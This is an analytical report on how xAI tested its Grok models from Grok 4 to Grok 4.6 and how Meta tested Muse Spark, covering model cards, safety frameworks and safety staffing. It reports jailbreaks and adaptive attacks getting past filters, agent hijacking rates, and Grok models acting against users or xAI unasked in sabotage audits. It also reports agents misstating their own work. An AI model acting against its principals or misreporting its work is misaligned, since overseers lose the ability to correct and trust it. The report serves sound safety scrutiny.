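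xAI also gives little detail about elicitation. The model had tools for the hacking challenges, but the company doesn't explain whether "removing safeguards" meant using a helpful-only model or merely switching off filters and instructions, which could have left the scores too low. xAI didn't test whether Grok 4 could speed up AI research. It didn't test radiological or nuclear knowledge either, reasoning that governments restrict the important information and guard the materials.

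### Safeguards and a missing evaluator

xAI concluded that Grok 4 posed a low overall risk of misuse, even though it beat experts at biology. That conclusion depends on the safeguards. The company had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and put a refusal policy in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The prompt also warned it about jailbreaks. Separate filters blocked requests about biological and chemical weapons. For hacking, xAI relied on refusals alone because outside testing had found the model less able than a human professional to carry out a complete attack.

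*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that xAI relied on these protections without red-teaming them. xAI had tried jailbreaks on a fixed set of requests, which can't show what a persistent attacker would find by adapting to each refusal. The blogger reports that after the card came out, Grok 4 still answered a direct request about making a chemical weapon, though it stopped about a week later. One possible explanation is that xAI's test requests all announced a criminal purpose, while a real attacker can ask without stating one. That would explain the near-perfect refusal score, but not why filters that xAI described as already in place failed.

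The outside testing is also hard to assess. The first version of the card named UK AISI as the evaluator. According to a passage preserved by AI Lab Watch, the institute found that Grok 4 without safeguards might plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. It also found that the model fell short of professionals in a realistic hacking test. On 21 or 22 August, xAI removed the passage and the institute's name without announcing the change or updating the card's date. It kept the hacking claim but credited it to an unnamed third party.

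The blogger finds the deletion somewhat suspicious but doesn't know what happened. There may be an innocent reason, such as the institute not wanting xAI to publicise its work. When a member of the British parliament asked about the institute's assessment of Grok, the minister declined to discuss which models the institute tests, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, 2026, *Grok*). If the deleted passage was accurate, Grok 4 had received a more demanding cyber test than any xAI reported running itself.

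### Before the launch, or only by August?

The card does not include the test dates or the names or number of people who did the work, though AI Lab Watch believed that xAI had only a few safety staff. xAI describes its results as applying to the versions "now available to our customers", which suggests that the results date from August rather than July.

The refusal results almost certainly date from August. They depend heavily on safety instructions in the system prompt, which xAI apparently added that month, according to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Whatever xAI measured before the launch, these results don't show how the product behaved in July.

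The knowledge scores could be older. xAI had named the virology test, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench in a draft policy in February, and it could have run all four in the days before a launch. This and Hendrycks's statement make it plausible that xAI had at least some of the biology results by 9 July, although the card proves only that it had them by 20 August.

Earlier testing wouldn't necessarily make xAI look better. If xAI had the biology scores before the launch, it released a model it knew could outscore virologists, apparently with safeguards that an amateur could get past. Otherwise, it released the model without knowing it could do so. The practical danger may still have been small, and xAI itself warns that high scores don't necessarily mean more risk. But Marks had asked whether the results would call for additional safeguards, and in August xAI said they did.

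### The risk framework, from February to August

xAI had no finished safety framework when it released Grok 4. xAI (2025) had published a draft on 10 February, around the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul, and promised an updated version within three months. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it may never have covered Grok 4. A revision dated 20 February (xAI, 2025) let the model answer otherwise restricted requests if the information was already easy to find. In *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, Çelebi (2025) reported, citing the watchdog group The Midas Project, that xAI had missed its 10 May deadline for the update. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged xAI to strengthen the draft and publish its evaluations in future cards.

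xAI included numerical limits in the draft but labelled them as examples and left the actual thresholds for later. Grok 4's scores exceeded the example limit on every knowledge and hacking test that appears in both the draft and the published results.

| Test | Example limit in the February draft | Grok 4, version for other companies' software |
|---|---|---|
| Virology test | 15% | 60% (questions without images) |
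| BioLP-bench | 20% | 47% |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | 87% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 50% | 79% |
| Cybench | 30% | 43% |
| MASK, rate of lying | under 50% | 43% |

The limits seem to apply to a model with its safeguards on, when refusals would count as wrong answers. xAI measured Grok 4 with its safeguards off, so the first five rows shouldn't be read as broken promises. OpenAI's much older GPT-4 had already scored 82.2% on the WMDP biology questions, so a limit of 65% makes little sense as a measure of raw knowledge. Even so, a low score with safeguards on would show only that the model refuses those particular questions.

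xAI (2025) published the finished framework alongside the card on 20 August, and dropped the limits on knowledge and hacking tests. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* counts the framework as six months late under the Seoul promise. Under the framework, xAI can release a model only if the model lies less than half the time on MASK and answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in a biology and chemistry set that xAI built with SecureBio.

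The card doesn't show whether Grok 4 met the biology and chemistry threshold. The refusal results come from a broader set of criminal requests, and xAI didn't publish a score on the set it had built with SecureBio. Grok 4 did meet the MASK threshold, but AI Lab Watch argues that this means very little. In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo and is asked whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that lies to please an employer isn't necessarily pursuing its own goals, and a model that is pursuing them might answer honestly whenever it suspects a test. A 50% limit on lying is also very generous, especially since evasive answers don't count as lies.

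The framework is stronger on biological and chemical weapons. With help from SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and others, xAI identified five critical steps in making such weapons, including planning an attack and obtaining restricted materials, and targeted its filters at those steps. This is a sensible way for a small team to use outside expertise, but xAI still has to find out whether the filters work.

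xAI also weakened other commitments between the February draft and the final version in August. In the draft, xAI intended to run its chosen tests before public deployment and have internal and external red teams attack the safeguards. The final version omits both commitments and presents the public's use of Grok on X, Musk's social network, as a way to find risks quickly, although this would mean finding some of them after release. Under the draft, xAI would shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe materially more likely, but under the final version it "may" do so. The draft also proposed naming a person responsible for each of three areas, which were weapons of mass destruction, cyber, and loss of control. The final version mentions such "risk owners" but doesn't assign them areas or give anyone the power to stop a launch, and it has xAI "balance various factors" when deciding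 on a release.

xAI (2026) has since issued a newer framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026. The MASK limit came under strain much sooner. About a week after setting it, xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant, an exception that the framework didn't contain.

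## xAI's safety staff and the testing of later Grok models

For most of 2025, the xAI team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok, had two or three people, according to two insiders. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported this in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026, and wrote that OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. Musk and xAI did not answer the newspaper's detailed request for comment.

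The figure depends on whom the two insiders counted. Engineers outside the team may have run some of the evaluations, and a few senior leaders in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behaviour shared responsibility for preventing widespread harm. But a team of that size would help explain why every dangerous-capability evaluation in the Grok 4 card came from outside the company. Three people can run existing question sets, but they would struggle to also recruit specialists, build agent tests and attack the safeguards, especially when xAI released four models between July and November. Money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since the company employed hundreds of "AI tutors" to label Grok's answers.

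In early December 2025, three of the senior leaders announced that they were leaving. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, has also left. xAI then tried to recruit more people for its AI safety team, but the advertisements Siddiqui and colleagues describe were at least partly for moderation work. One was for an engineer to build models that detect abuse, spam and child safety violations, another was for a manager to handle law enforcement requests, and neither job requires the ability to judge a virology protocol.

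SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, and xAI now also trades as SpaceXAI. The merged company has since laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. These were product staff, so the layoffs don't show whether the safety team has grown or shrunk. None of the company's model cards includes that team's size.

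### The image-editing scandal

In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter a photograph of a real person. Users had Grok put women into tiny bikinis and sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. *Grok and @grok on X*, by the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, gives a rate of nearly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" requests an hour in early January. The two figures are hard to compare because one counts images and the other counts requests.

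Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and that the model refuses to produce anything illegal. xAI first limited image generation to paying accounts. X then announced that it would block revealing pictures of real people wherever the law forbids them. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. PC Gamer reported that SpaceX, in the filing for its share offering, disclosed investigations and lawsuits over the images.

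People inside both companies had seen the problem months earlier. X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and they had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. From spring 2025 onwards, someone who worked on xAI's image generator often saw requests to "undress" people, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views. By Siddiqui and colleagues' account, management ignored information the companies already had, so more testing would have made little difference.

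The scandal is much weaker evidence about xAI's testing for weapons-related dangers. It concerned an image tool, and preventing it was mainly a job for content moderators. xAI had also chosen to allow more sexual material while Musk pressed staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. The company had no similar commercial reason to help people make pathogens, and by then it had filters against biological and chemical weapons requests. Still, anyone at xAI who found an alarming biology result would have needed a manager to act on it, and the handling of the image warnings suggests that managers might not have done so.

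Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok and left xAI in September 2025, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kim had repeatedly criticised xAI for not making safety a priority and worried that Grok could spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither company had commented when that report appeared. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim now heads a think tank on AI safety.

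*xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the lawsuit, quotes Kim's description of reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after the "MechaHitler" episode. If that is right, Kim took part in some of xAI's testing and was in a position to know about it. But these are one side's allegations, and the news reports don't mention a particular weapons test that xAI skipped or ignored.

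### Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1

The later model cards contain more direct evidence about the testing. Between September 2025 and August 2026, xAI published cards for five models after Grok 4. The main results that can be followed from one to the next are these:

| Test | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology test | 54.5% | 61% | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
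| WMDP, biology | 85.2% | 87% | 91% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| Cybench | 30% | 39% | 53% | not reported | not reported |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks | 8% | 14% | 30% | not reported | not reported |
| AgentDojo, successful hijackings | 0% | 5% | 33% | not reported | not reported |
| Persuasion game | 12% | 0% | 8% | not reported | not reported |
| MASK, rate of lying | 47% | 49% | 27% | 0.67% | 1.9% |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 are for the versions that reason before answering, and their virology scores exclude questions with images. xAI modified MASK for Grok 4.20 and changed the grading for the two models after it, so the models' honesty improved less than the last row suggests.

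Grok 4 Fast is a cheaper version of Grok 4 that can also answer without reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, states that the company ran the tests before release on a near-final version of the model. This was better practice than with Grok 4, where the timing of the tests is still unclear.

In its new safety framework a month earlier, xAI had made a lying rate below 50% on MASK a condition of release. Grok 4 Fast narrowly met this condition with reasoning on, but lied 63% of the time with reasoning off. xAI found that a short instruction to be truthful lowered the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, which was still over the limit. It didn't include the instruction in the product's system prompt, but advised developers who needed a truthful model to add such an instruction themselves and keep reasoning on.

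xAI doesn't mention the limit anywhere in the card, and it rated the model's overall risk as low. This was the second such release in about three weeks. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, had the same complaint about the first, Grok Code Fast 1. xAI's excuse for that model doesn't apply to Grok 4 Fast, which is a general assistant.

xAI's test of political bias also went badly. Grok 4 Fast averaged 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without, more than double Grok 4's score. xAI dropped the test from the next card. It published a differently designed bias measure for Grok 4.5, on which the model scored 20.4%, and left that out for Grok 4.6.

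xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, corrects an error in the earlier cards. xAI had described its main refusal test as covering requests in several languages, but because of a wrong setting it had scored only the English ones. The near-perfect refusal score in the Grok 4 card was therefore a score for English. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests with reasoning and 5% without. xAI deserves some credit for publishing the mistake, which no outsider could have found because the test is private. But the mistake had gone unnoticed through at least two cards, and it concerned the safeguard on which xAI's judgement of low risk mostly depended.

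For Grok 4.1, xAI also measured how often its input filter failed to block requests for restricted knowledge. The filter missed 3% of direct biology requests and none of the chemistry requests. When xAI added text designed to mislead the filter, the filter missed 20% of biology requests and 12% of chemistry requests. The results for direct requests suggest that Grok 4.1 would meet the framework's other numerical condition, the limit of 1 in 20 on restricted queries. However, xAI doesn't make this comparison, and the two tests may use different questions. A 20% miss rate is high against someone trying to get past the filter, though the model itself might refuse some of the requests that get through.

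xAI broadened its biology tests by adding three test sets, on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, reading scientific figures and planning genetic cloning. Grok 4.1 matched the human score of 79% on the first and fell well short of the human scores on the other two. All three sets were public, so adding them took little effort. xAI doesn't report any work by external evaluators on Grok 4 Fast or Grok 4.1.

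Grok 4.1 lied slightly more often than Grok 4 on the unmodified MASK test, and it gave in to a user's wrong suggestion 19% of the time, compared with 7% for Grok 4. xAI wrote that training had reduced both tendencies. The company may have meant that the model would have been worse without the training, but it published no score for a version without that training.

### Grok 4.20 and its alignment audit

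xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, when the model was already public. It describes the widest set of tests xAI has published. The main addition was an automated alignment audit, which xAI ran with an internal tool based on Petri 2.0, a tool by Anthropic researchers. Staff write short scenarios by hand, and the auditing tool turns each into a detailed situation in which the model has tools and comes under pressure to misbehave. xAI then counts how often it does.

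In the sabotage scenarios, the model finds evidence that the people it works for are doing something terrible, such as deliberately flooding a village. xAI checks whether it acts against them without being asked. Grok 4.20 did so in 14% of the scenarios involving users and 4% of those involving xAI, compared with 23% and 12% for Grok 4. In 9% of the audit, the model said it might be in a test. xAI acknowledges that the model could also have recognised tests without saying so.

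The audit also found a new weakness in Grok 4.20, which followed system prompts written by developers who build on it more faithfully than earlier models did, including when the prompts encouraged misuse. It cooperated with such misuse 32% of the time, compared with 16% for Grok 4. This is a useful result that question sets can't produce. Adapting another lab's tool was also a sensible choice for a company with few safety staff.

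xAI gave external evaluators an early version of the model. Some tested its refusals, focusing on catastrophic risks, and xAI also had outsiders look for deception and scheming. The company doesn't name any of them or publish their findings, so readers can't assess the testing. The evaluators also may never have seen the version that xAI released.

The most worrying figures in the card are for agents. Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, about twice the rate for Grok 4. In AgentDojo, attackers hijacked it 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4, which is a concern for any company that lets the model read its email. Below the results, however, xAI wrote that its safety training had greatly improved the system's robustness and concluded that the model posed no significantly greater risk than earlier generations.

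The sentence about robustness also appears word for word in the card for Grok 4.1, whose hijacking rate was 5%. xAI also carried over a passage saying that the model scores below the human baseline on the genetic cloning questions. That was true of Grok 4.1, but Grok 4.20 scored 67%, above the human baseline of 60%. The numbers in the tables may well be right, but it seems that nobody compared them carefully with the conclusions. In both cases, the old text makes the model look safer than the new results do.

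xAI also left a gap in its elicitation. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together, and the company ran its biology, chemistry and cyber tests only on the single agent. If several agents are better at difficult technical work, which is presumably why xAI offers the option, the scores are too low for the product as a whole. On cyber risk, xAI reasoned that the model didn't exceed the current frontier of capability and therefore didn't substantially add to the danger. That argument works only if the most capable existing models are themselves safe enough.

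### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July, and Park (2026) wrote in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that it came without a model card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. The six-day delay was much shorter than the six weeks for Grok 4, but customers still had the model before they could read about its risks.

The new card had a different purpose from its predecessors. SpaceXAI states that it is mainly meant to show where the model is most useful, and more than half of it covers coding, office work and similar skills. It no longer includes the alignment audit or the persuasion game. It also omits AgentHarm and AgentDojo, the two agent tests on which Grok 4.20 had done so badly, even though SpaceXAI promotes Grok 4.5 as its most autonomous model yet. The company doesn't explain why it left these tests out, and it may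 have kept running them without publishing the results.

Some of the replacement tests are harder than the old ones. In CyberGym, a model must reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known software flaws, which is closer to real attacks than solving Cybench's puzzles. SpaceXAI also wrote its own hacking tasks, HackerBench, which include requests that the model should refuse. Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of those requests. The card also has new results on child safety and self-harm, but it describes no external evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

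SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 lied in 0.67% of cases on its regraded version of MASK, which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is reasonable, since the original test can penalise a model for following an employer's script. Grok 4.5 did less well on another honesty test, which SpaceXAI placed among the coding results and which compares what the model reports having done with what it actually did. Only 84% of its reports were fully true, though rival models scored lower. About one report in six therefore contained something false, which matters a great deal when nobody is supervising the agent.

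SpaceXAI revised the card on 20 July. In the first version, Grok 4.5 led the CyberGym comparison with 80.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored zero because it refused every task. SpaceXAI had switched off its own model's safeguards but not its rival's. Where possible, the revised card uses scores that other developers published for their models without safeguards, and Grok 4.5 falls to third place. The revision also introduced a mistake, as the results for a web search test are now identical to those for an unrelated test of predictions from databases.

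SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the same date that the company's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives for Grok 4.6's release in the European Union. Five days later, SpaceXAI revised the card to correct the results of the HackerBench, self-harm and MASK safety tests, among others. SpaceXAI doesn't give the earlier figures or explain what went wrong, so a reader who has only the revised card can't tell whether the errors were trivial or had made the model look much safer.

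The safety results take up 11 of about 40 pages. The company ran the cyber capability tests without safeguards. Grok 4.6 scored only slightly higher than Grok 4.5, with 79.7% versus 79.0% on CyberGym and 39.8% versus 35.2% on CVE-Bench. The largest gain was in finding and fixing security problems in code, which supports SpaceXAI's view that the progress mostly helps defenders.

SpaceXAI also gave an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 to external evaluators, who it says corroborated its cyber results. This is the right kind of access, and better than SecureBio had when it tested a version of GPT-5.5 that still refused requests. But the company does not name the evaluators or give their scores. It is much more open about tests of the model's usefulness, and thanks 14 organisations for running benchmarks, most of which measure skills such as legal work and computer-aided design. One of them, Scale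 AI, also ran a safety test and found that Grok 4.6 responded correctly to 97.9% of requests about radiological and nuclear weapons.

Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, higher than any other Grok model since Grok 4 Fast and about three times the human experts' score. SpaceXAI still concludes that the model is below the safety thresholds in its framework and would give only limited help to someone already trained. The claim about trained people may be true, because a virologist who already knows how to fix a failed experiment gains less from the model than a beginner does. But the usual worry about biological weapons is that AI will help people without such training, and the company doesn't address them in this conclusion.

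Two of the biology results are also difficult to interpret. SpaceXAI's own companion to the virology test combines questions the model should answer with questions it should refuse into a single accuracy score. A rise from 44.1% to 47.8% could mean that the model knows more, refuses better, or both. In July, SpaceXAI described Grok 4.5's score of 90.9% on the WMDP questions as a result with safeguards on. In August, it listed the same figure among results with safeguards off. Both descriptions could be accurate if the safeguards never blocked a question, but that would mean they did nothing to keep the model from showing this knowledge.

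The results for the safeguards are mostly good. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of requests in SpaceXAI's standard set of jailbreaks and refused every dangerous request in the company's sets on biological and chemical weapons. It did worse on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, complying with 3.9% of requests, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5. Apart from StrongREJECT and Scale AI's test, SpaceXAI wrote most of the questions itself, so it could have trained the model on similar ones. It reports trying multi-turn attacks, an advance on the fixed, single requests it used for Grok 4. It doesn't describe a campaign in which experts spent hours trying to break the safeguards, like the one in which UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

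The filters may also cover fewer products than they once did. In September 2025, xAI said that all its products had filters for biological and chemical weapons. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI mentions filters on "some deployment surfaces" and doesn't specify which. If a developer can reach the model through a service without filters, only the model's training and system prompt are left to prevent misuse.

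### AI research as a selling point

SpaceXAI reports Grok 4.6's skill at AI research under the heading "R&D enablement", alongside its coding and engineering abilities. One internal test used tasks from its engineers' daily work, such as finding out why a training run had gone wrong or checking training data. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1%, compared with 55.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two others measured how well models could speed up the software that runs them.

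The company also tried an earlier version of Grok 4.6 on real work, asking it to make the company's chat service faster. In five hours the model went through 297 possible improvements, discarded those that made no measurable difference and proposed seven changes. Three are now in use, and together they increased the speed of reading prompts by 3.1% and of writing answers by 1.5%. These gains are small, but the model found them by itself and they apply to a large commercial service.

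SpaceXAI writes that models which contribute to their own training will help produce more capable models. OpenAI sets a threshold for this ability in its safety framework, but SpaceXAI doesn't include AI research among the seven safety domains in the card, which include cyber, biology and mental health. SpaceXAI has done much of the measurement that a safety assessment would need, but it hasn't published a level at which the results would concern it.

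This makes the loss of the alignment audit more serious, because a model that changes its developer's production code has better opportunities for sabotage than one that only answers questions. xAI measured Grok 4.20's tendency to sabotage but not its ability to do AI research. For Grok 4.6, it published results on AI research ability but none on sabotage tendency. Its only published results on Grok 4.6's dispositions come from MASK and a test of whether the model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees.

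### Whether a bad result can stop a launch

xAI kept the two numerical limits, one on lying and one on restricted biology and chemistry answers, in the framework it issued on 30 December 2025 to comply with a new California law. It called these limits its criteria for accepting the risk of deployment and planned to add others.

The same document lets xAI set these limits aside when the benefits of releasing a certain kind of model outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark has found. xAI's example is a model that is dangerous in attackers' hands but helps trusted defenders more. That example is sensible, but the wording is broad enough to cover a release like Grok Code Fast 1. xAI also continues to "balance various factors" when deciding on a launch. A result above a limit would therefore have required an explanation at most, and the framework doesn't clearly require the company to publish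 one.

In some ways the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 is much stricter. xAI now requires a model's risk to be acceptable before release, and promises to include a safety margin in that judgment. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It calls for a full assessment of the company's frontier models at least once a year, and smaller evaluations after events such as a model update.

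But the framework no longer includes the two numerical limits, and xAI published nothing to replace them. It refers to thresholds and tiers of risk without defining them, and leaves the final decision to an overall judgement of the evidence. Readers therefore can't check the statement that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's thresholds. xAI may have set the numbers in an internal document or given them to regulators, but without them readers can't tell whether 67.4% on the virology test was close to the limit, or what score would have led the company to hold the model back.

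Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 would easily have met the old limit on lying, at least with the new grading, and probably the other limit too, judging by their refusal scores. The old limits were valuable mainly because outsiders could use them to catch xAI breaking its own rule, as happened with the coding model. Under the June framework, nobody outside xAI could establish such a breach from a test score.

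The cards also don't cover everything in the new framework. Harmful manipulation is one of its four areas, but SpaceXAI published no manipulation test for Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6. For loss of control, the framework describes red-teaming agents in controlled environments, but neither card reports results from this. xAI promises to document its assessments, not to publish them, so these tests may exist. In December, it listed the share of its code that its models write as something it might disclose. The company left that item out of the June framework, just as it began to advertise Grok's contribution to its own development.

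There is one sign that test results have influenced xAI's decisions. In the cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, the company says it introduced its biology and chemistry filters in response to high scores on the knowledge tests. But it still released the products, with the filters added. None of the five cards describes a launch that xAI delayed or cancelled because of a result, and the company released Grok 4 Fast in a mode that failed one of the two published conditions.

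Neither framework names a person or committee with the power to stop a release, and neither identifies the "risk owners", who were also unidentified in August 2025. In December, xAI promised that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously and without retaliation. The June version mentions employee reports only as one of several ways to learn of an incident.

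## Meta's testing from Llama 4 to the Muse models

When Meta released the open-weight Llama 4 models in April 2025, its model card listed three critical risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons, child safety, and cyberattacks. Meta described expert-designed tests of whether the models could help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, but it gave no scores. It also tested whether the models could automate cyberattacks and exploit security flaws. It concluded that they didn't plausibly enable a catastrophe, but again gave no figures. The card is fair evidence that Meta ran tests, but it doesn't show how hard the testers tried or how close the models came to a limit.

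Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes some of the results missing from the Llama 4 model card a year earlier, because it uses Llama 4 Maverick as a comparison for the new model. Maverick scored 26.1% on SecureBio's virology test, slightly above the human experts' score, and 85.9% on the WMDP biology questions, about the same as Grok 4. Meta had therefore irrevocably given the public a model that could match virologists at troubleshooting questions. The practical danger was probably small, since novices with stronger models gained little in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

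Meta also faced accusations in April 2025 that it had manipulated an earlier model's test results. A former Meta AI executive denied that the company had trained on test questions, according to Fortune (2026). The dispute was about performance rather than safety, but it gave outsiders a reason to want evidence beyond Meta's own claims.

### A new lab and a new framework

Meta then rebuilt its AI work around a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes the launch as a test of Mark Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar investment in AI. Wang is Meta's chief AI officer. *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) calls the release a clean break from Llama, partly because Meta kept the model proprietary.

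Because Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, it could rely on safeguards that it couldn't have enforced on downloaded copies of Llama 4. It offered the model only through its own assistant, Meta AI, with no API for other companies to build on.

Meta tested Muse Spark under the second version of its safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The first version, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks, chemical weapons and biological weapons. The second also covers loss of control, which Meta defines as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant impact on the world, with no feasible way to regain that ability.

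Meta lists threat scenarios for each area. In one, a small group with low or moderate skill learns enough to succeed at complex chemical or biological work. A model is "high risk" if releasing it could substantially contribute to any of these scenarios, and Meta may then release it only with safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

Meta credits the report to two groups, the lab's Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team and an AI Security Team, but doesn't state how many people work in either. The report is more than 150 pages long, and Meta used contractors for some of the testing: Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio for the chemical and biological tests, Irregular and Charlemagne Labs for cyber, and Apollo Research for alignment. The use of so many contractors is better evidence of Meta's budget than of the size of its safety staff.

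Meta is clearer than xAI about who decides. Chief AI officer Alexandr Wang and the director of alignment and risk made the main decisions on whether Muse Spark had crossed a threshold, after consulting the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. This arrangement is weak because Wang is also responsible for Meta's AI models and so has a strong interest in releasing them. Meta's account of its governance mentions no independent body that could overrule Wang and the director.

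Meta gave early versions of the model to a small percentage of its users before the final assessment. It had already done a preliminary risk assessment, and the chemical and biological safeguards were switched on.

### How Meta reached "high risk"

Meta first tested skills useful to both legitimate researchers and attackers. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the virology test, more than twice the experts' score and close to the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also beat experts on companion tests on molecular biology and human pathogens. Using DNA analysis software, it scored 97.3% on routine sequence work. SecureBio's agent test includes a task in which the model must alter DNA fragments to pass the checks synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. The helpful-only version of Muse Spark scored 54.1% on it.

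A vaccine developer needs many of the same skills, so high scores on these tests don't show how much the model would help an attacker. Meta therefore worked with Faculty to build 44 tasks around the steps where a real attacker would probably get stuck. Fifteen covered making chemical weapons, 16 covered obtaining, producing and releasing biological ones, and 13 covered practical matters such as planning and avoiding detection. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta counted the model's answers as "possibly enabling" if they averaged at least 50% of the points, and "likely enabling" if they averaged at least 70%.

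The helpful-only version reached the lower mark on 10 of the chemical tasks, 8 of the biological ones and 12 of the practical ones. The best of three unnamed open-weight models reached it on 8, 9 and 12 respectively. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk", although it could have argued that the model added little danger because people could already download something about as good. xAI made a similar argument about the cyber risks of Grok 4.20.

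The scores could be too high or too low. Meta ran the tasks without internet access or other tools, and it acknowledges that the model would probably do much better with them. The experts disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attack, so Meta left these "critical failures" out of the published scores. An answer could therefore earn most of the points despite an error that made the whole plan fail. Even the helpful-only version refused many requests because Meta couldn't fully remove the safety material from its training, so the testers had to jailbreak it to get usable answers.

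Meta based the rating on all the results rather than a single score, and had a second group of consultants review some of the tasks and answers. It decided that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to one of its threat scenarios. Meta was right to require evidence that ruled out this risk before giving a lower rating. SpaceXAI, by contrast, placed Grok 4.6 below its unpublished thresholds despite a higher virology score.

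Meta's framework also covers well-resourced experts who use a model to develop a new biological weapon. Meta thought Muse Spark might pose a similar risk in this area, but postponed the full assessment until a future release required it, because outsiders couldn't yet connect the model to specialised software.

Meta draws at least one careless conclusion in the report. It writes that Muse Spark matched or beat the other models on all but one of five computational biology tasks. By the report's own figures, GPT-5.4 beat it on all five, averaging 58.5 to Muse Spark's 46.2. This mistake makes Muse Spark look more dangerous than it was, unlike the outdated sentences in xAI's cards.

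### From "high" to "moderate or lower"

To reduce the risk, Meta relied on refusals, measures to deter people who keep trying, and monitoring for worrying patterns in a user's activity over time. It published figures only for the refusals, and kept many details of the other safeguards secret so that attackers couldn't exploit them. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means outsiders can judge only part of Meta's case.

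In the published results, Meta AI does well at refusing direct requests. In BioTIER, a SecureBio set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, it refused 98.0% of the harmful ones, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 75% for GPT-5.4. The gap was much wider on the virology questions that SecureBio thinks a model should decline, where Meta AI refused 86.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 47.6% and GPT-5.4 8.6%. Meta also tested refusals in the languages most common on its services, and the results barely changed. xAI had tried to run the same kind of check for Grok 4 but did it incorrectly.

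The case is weaker against someone trying to get around the refusals. Meta tried five standard jailbreaks on the biology prompts, including a role-play persona and requests disguised as poems, and Meta AI still refused 92.6% to 99.2% of the time. These jailbreaks were fixed templates, like those xAI tried on Grok 4. Meta lists attacks that adapt to the model's replies as future work.

Meta had already used adaptive attacks elsewhere in the report. In a test covering many kinds of forbidden content, an attacking AI that adapted over several turns of conversation succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time. The test left out Meta AI's filters and wasn't specific to weapons, so the figure doesn't show how often attempts to get weapons advice would have worked. But it does show how much better adaptive attacks can do than fixed ones. Outside experts who attacked the system by hand also found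 a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta had fixed most of them by launch, though apparently not all.

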